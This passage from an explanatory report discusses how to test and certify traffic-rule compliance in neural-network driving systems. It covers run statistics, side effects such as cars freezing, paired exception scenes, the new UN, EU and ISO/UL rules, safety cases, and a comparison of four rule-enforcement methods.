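A test without violations contains no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each location once. Smirnova and colleagues describe the benchmark's scale as statistically robust, which is reasonable for its overall averages but less so for a single sign.

How to analyse repeated runs depends on the claim being made. An approver who is judging one finished network should group the results by location, because the network is fixed and only the places it will drive through vary. A researcher who claims that a training method works should group the results by network, because another training run could turn out differently.

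The simplest way to test a claim about the training method is to average each network's runs and compare the averages. Suppose a developer trains five networks with rules and five without, and every network in the first group has a lower violation rate than every network in the second. There are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the results completely. If the rules had no effect, the probability of complete separation in either direction would therefore be 2/252, or 0.8%. With three networks in each group, it would be 2/20, or 10%, so even complete separation would miss the usual 5% threshold. More runs of the same six networks wouldn't change that. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between networks and between routes separately, uses more of the data but can't make up for having too few networks.

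### Looking for side effects

A car that doesn't move breaks very few rules, so a high compliance rate can hide failures to finish the route. T4PC's retrained cars got stuck or ran out of time more often in some tests. On TrafficSignBench, PlanT-2-FT broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of drives, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never arrived. Some of those cars crashed or left the road, so the test should record why each drive ended. It should also measure how long the car takes to set off once its way is clear.

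New UN rules for automated driving also require vehicles to avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a British proposal published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, would clarify that slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns are acceptable. Staying stopped at a green light with a clear road ahead would be harder to justify.

Most braking rules don't penalise sudden braking, and its danger may not show up in collision counts because simulated drivers often react perfectly. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car behind has to brake at 3.75 to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at 6, the car behind has to brake at 10, which is about the limit on a dry road. The test should therefore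 record how hard the car brakes, whether anything justified it, and how hard a following driver would have to brake.

Training a model to obey one rule may make it worse at obeying others, and the developer will only find out by testing those other rules. UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method with 398 criteria covering 12 driving tasks. A developer could start from a list like this and prioritize rules that call for the opposite action to the one trained. For example, a car trained on a braking rule may merge too slowly. The tests also need scenes in which several rules apply at once, which TrafficSignBench doesn't cover systematically.

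The approver shouldn't accept "no significant difference" as proof that nothing got worse. For example, the rise in Interfuser's vehicle collisions after T4PC training wasn't significant, but the data can't rule out a real increase. In a stricter test, the approver sets the largest acceptable increase in advance and requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the change to lie below it.

Literal compliance is a problem in scenes where a rule should give way to something more important. The best way to find it is with pairs of scenes that differ in one detail:

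- A van blocks the lane and the opposing lane is empty, so the car should pass. With oncoming traffic, it should wait.
- An ambulance approaches from behind, so the car should make room. Without the ambulance, it should stay in its lane.
- A police officer waves the car through a red light. Without the officer, it should stop.

A network that does the same thing in both versions hasn't learned the exception. Pairs can also reveal the opposite mistake, as when a car brakes equally hard after the developer changes a red light to green, which may mean it has learned to brake at every junction. But some pairs need careful interpretation. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the pedestrian-crossing sign, PlanT-2-FT still obeyed the rule in every drive, because the road markings and pedestrians provided the same information.

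Countries can differ on the correct behaviour, such as whether a driver may cross the line at a red light to let an ambulance through. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises proposed UN guidance on instructions such as "pull over" and "move out of the way", which may come from lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. A network that receives only camera images can't detect a siren, so no rule loss can train it to respond before the ambulance comes into view.

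### What standards and regulators ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two versions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and EU members. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

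The draft UN Regulation, No. 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of it on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. Countries that use the template are supposed to begin adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Inside Global Tech reported in May that the United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving.

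Under both versions, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. It must also have an audited process for managing safety and monitor its cars after release. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports that accompany UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

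A developer who chooses a limit of 0.1% for red lights therefore has to justify it. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), another British proposal, would ask manufacturers to explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver. The rules don't favour any training method. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety, calls them "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

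EU law already covers fully automated vehicles, but manufacturers can generally register only 1,500 of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Those cars must pass tests that include giving way at junctions, and the approval authority sets the pass marks. The EU's earlier regulation, available on its legal database EUR-Lex, also requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

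Two voluntary standards cover the engineering in more detail. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers safety requirements for a car's AI components, the data used to train and test them, and the argument that they are safe enough. As a publicly available specification, it needed less agreement than a full international standard. The third edition of UL 4600, published in 2023 by the American standards body UL, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark for road tests. Neither standard requires a rule loss.

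### A trained-in rule as evidence

Suppose a safety case claims that a car runs fewer than one red light in 1,000 within its permitted area. Only the closed-loop results support that figure, and tests with real camera images are needed to show how often the network recognises the light. The written rule shows that the developer identified the requirement, and the frame counts show that the training data included red lights. The rule loss helps explain why the network should stop at them.

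Training records can also weaken the claim that the constrained model is safer. For example, if a multiplier kept rising until the end of training, the developers should explain why in the safety case. A safety layer supports the claim only to the extent that perception error stays within the layer's bound.

The new UN rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, which need a human to supervise them. Under a separate set of UN rules, also on EUR-Lex, a driver-assistance system that starts a manoeuvre itself "shall be designed to follow the national traffic rules". The drafters use "designed to" for requirements that are easier to assess from the design than from performance. A rule loss fits this wording well because it is a documented design choice aimed at a specific traffic rule. But an assessor can't read a network's driving strategy from its weights, so the documents mainly show what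 the developer intended.

Testing has to continue after release because even a low violation rate adds up. If 1,500 cars each meet ten red lights a day and run 0.1% of them, the fleet runs 15 of the 15,000 red lights it meets each day. In about five hours, it could meet as many red lights as the 2,995 in the test, though many would be at the same junctions. The program that checked the rule in testing could also count violations on the road, if it works reliably on real sensor data.

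A developer can combine the four main ways of enforcing a rule, and the safety case should make a separate claim for each:

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it assures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule loss | Training frames with reliable information about when each rule applies, and access to the network's weights | Longer training and possible harm to other behaviour, but no extra computation in the car | Nothing about any single output. Tests may show fewer violations on average. |
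| Constrained reinforcement learning | A simulator with realistic road users, a program that detects violations and a cost limit | Very large amounts of simulated driving, unstable training and cars that may freeze | At best, an average cost within the limit in the simulator |
| Safety layer | An estimate of the scene, a model of the vehicle and a valid bound on perception error | Computation for every command, more cautious driving and situations with no permitted command | Every command satisfies the constraints, if the estimate, model and bound are right and a permitted command exists |
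| Runtime correction | A live description of the scene and control over the network's commands, but no access to its weights | Delay, a second perception system to maintain and possibly abrupt corrections | Correction of the violations that the program detects in time |
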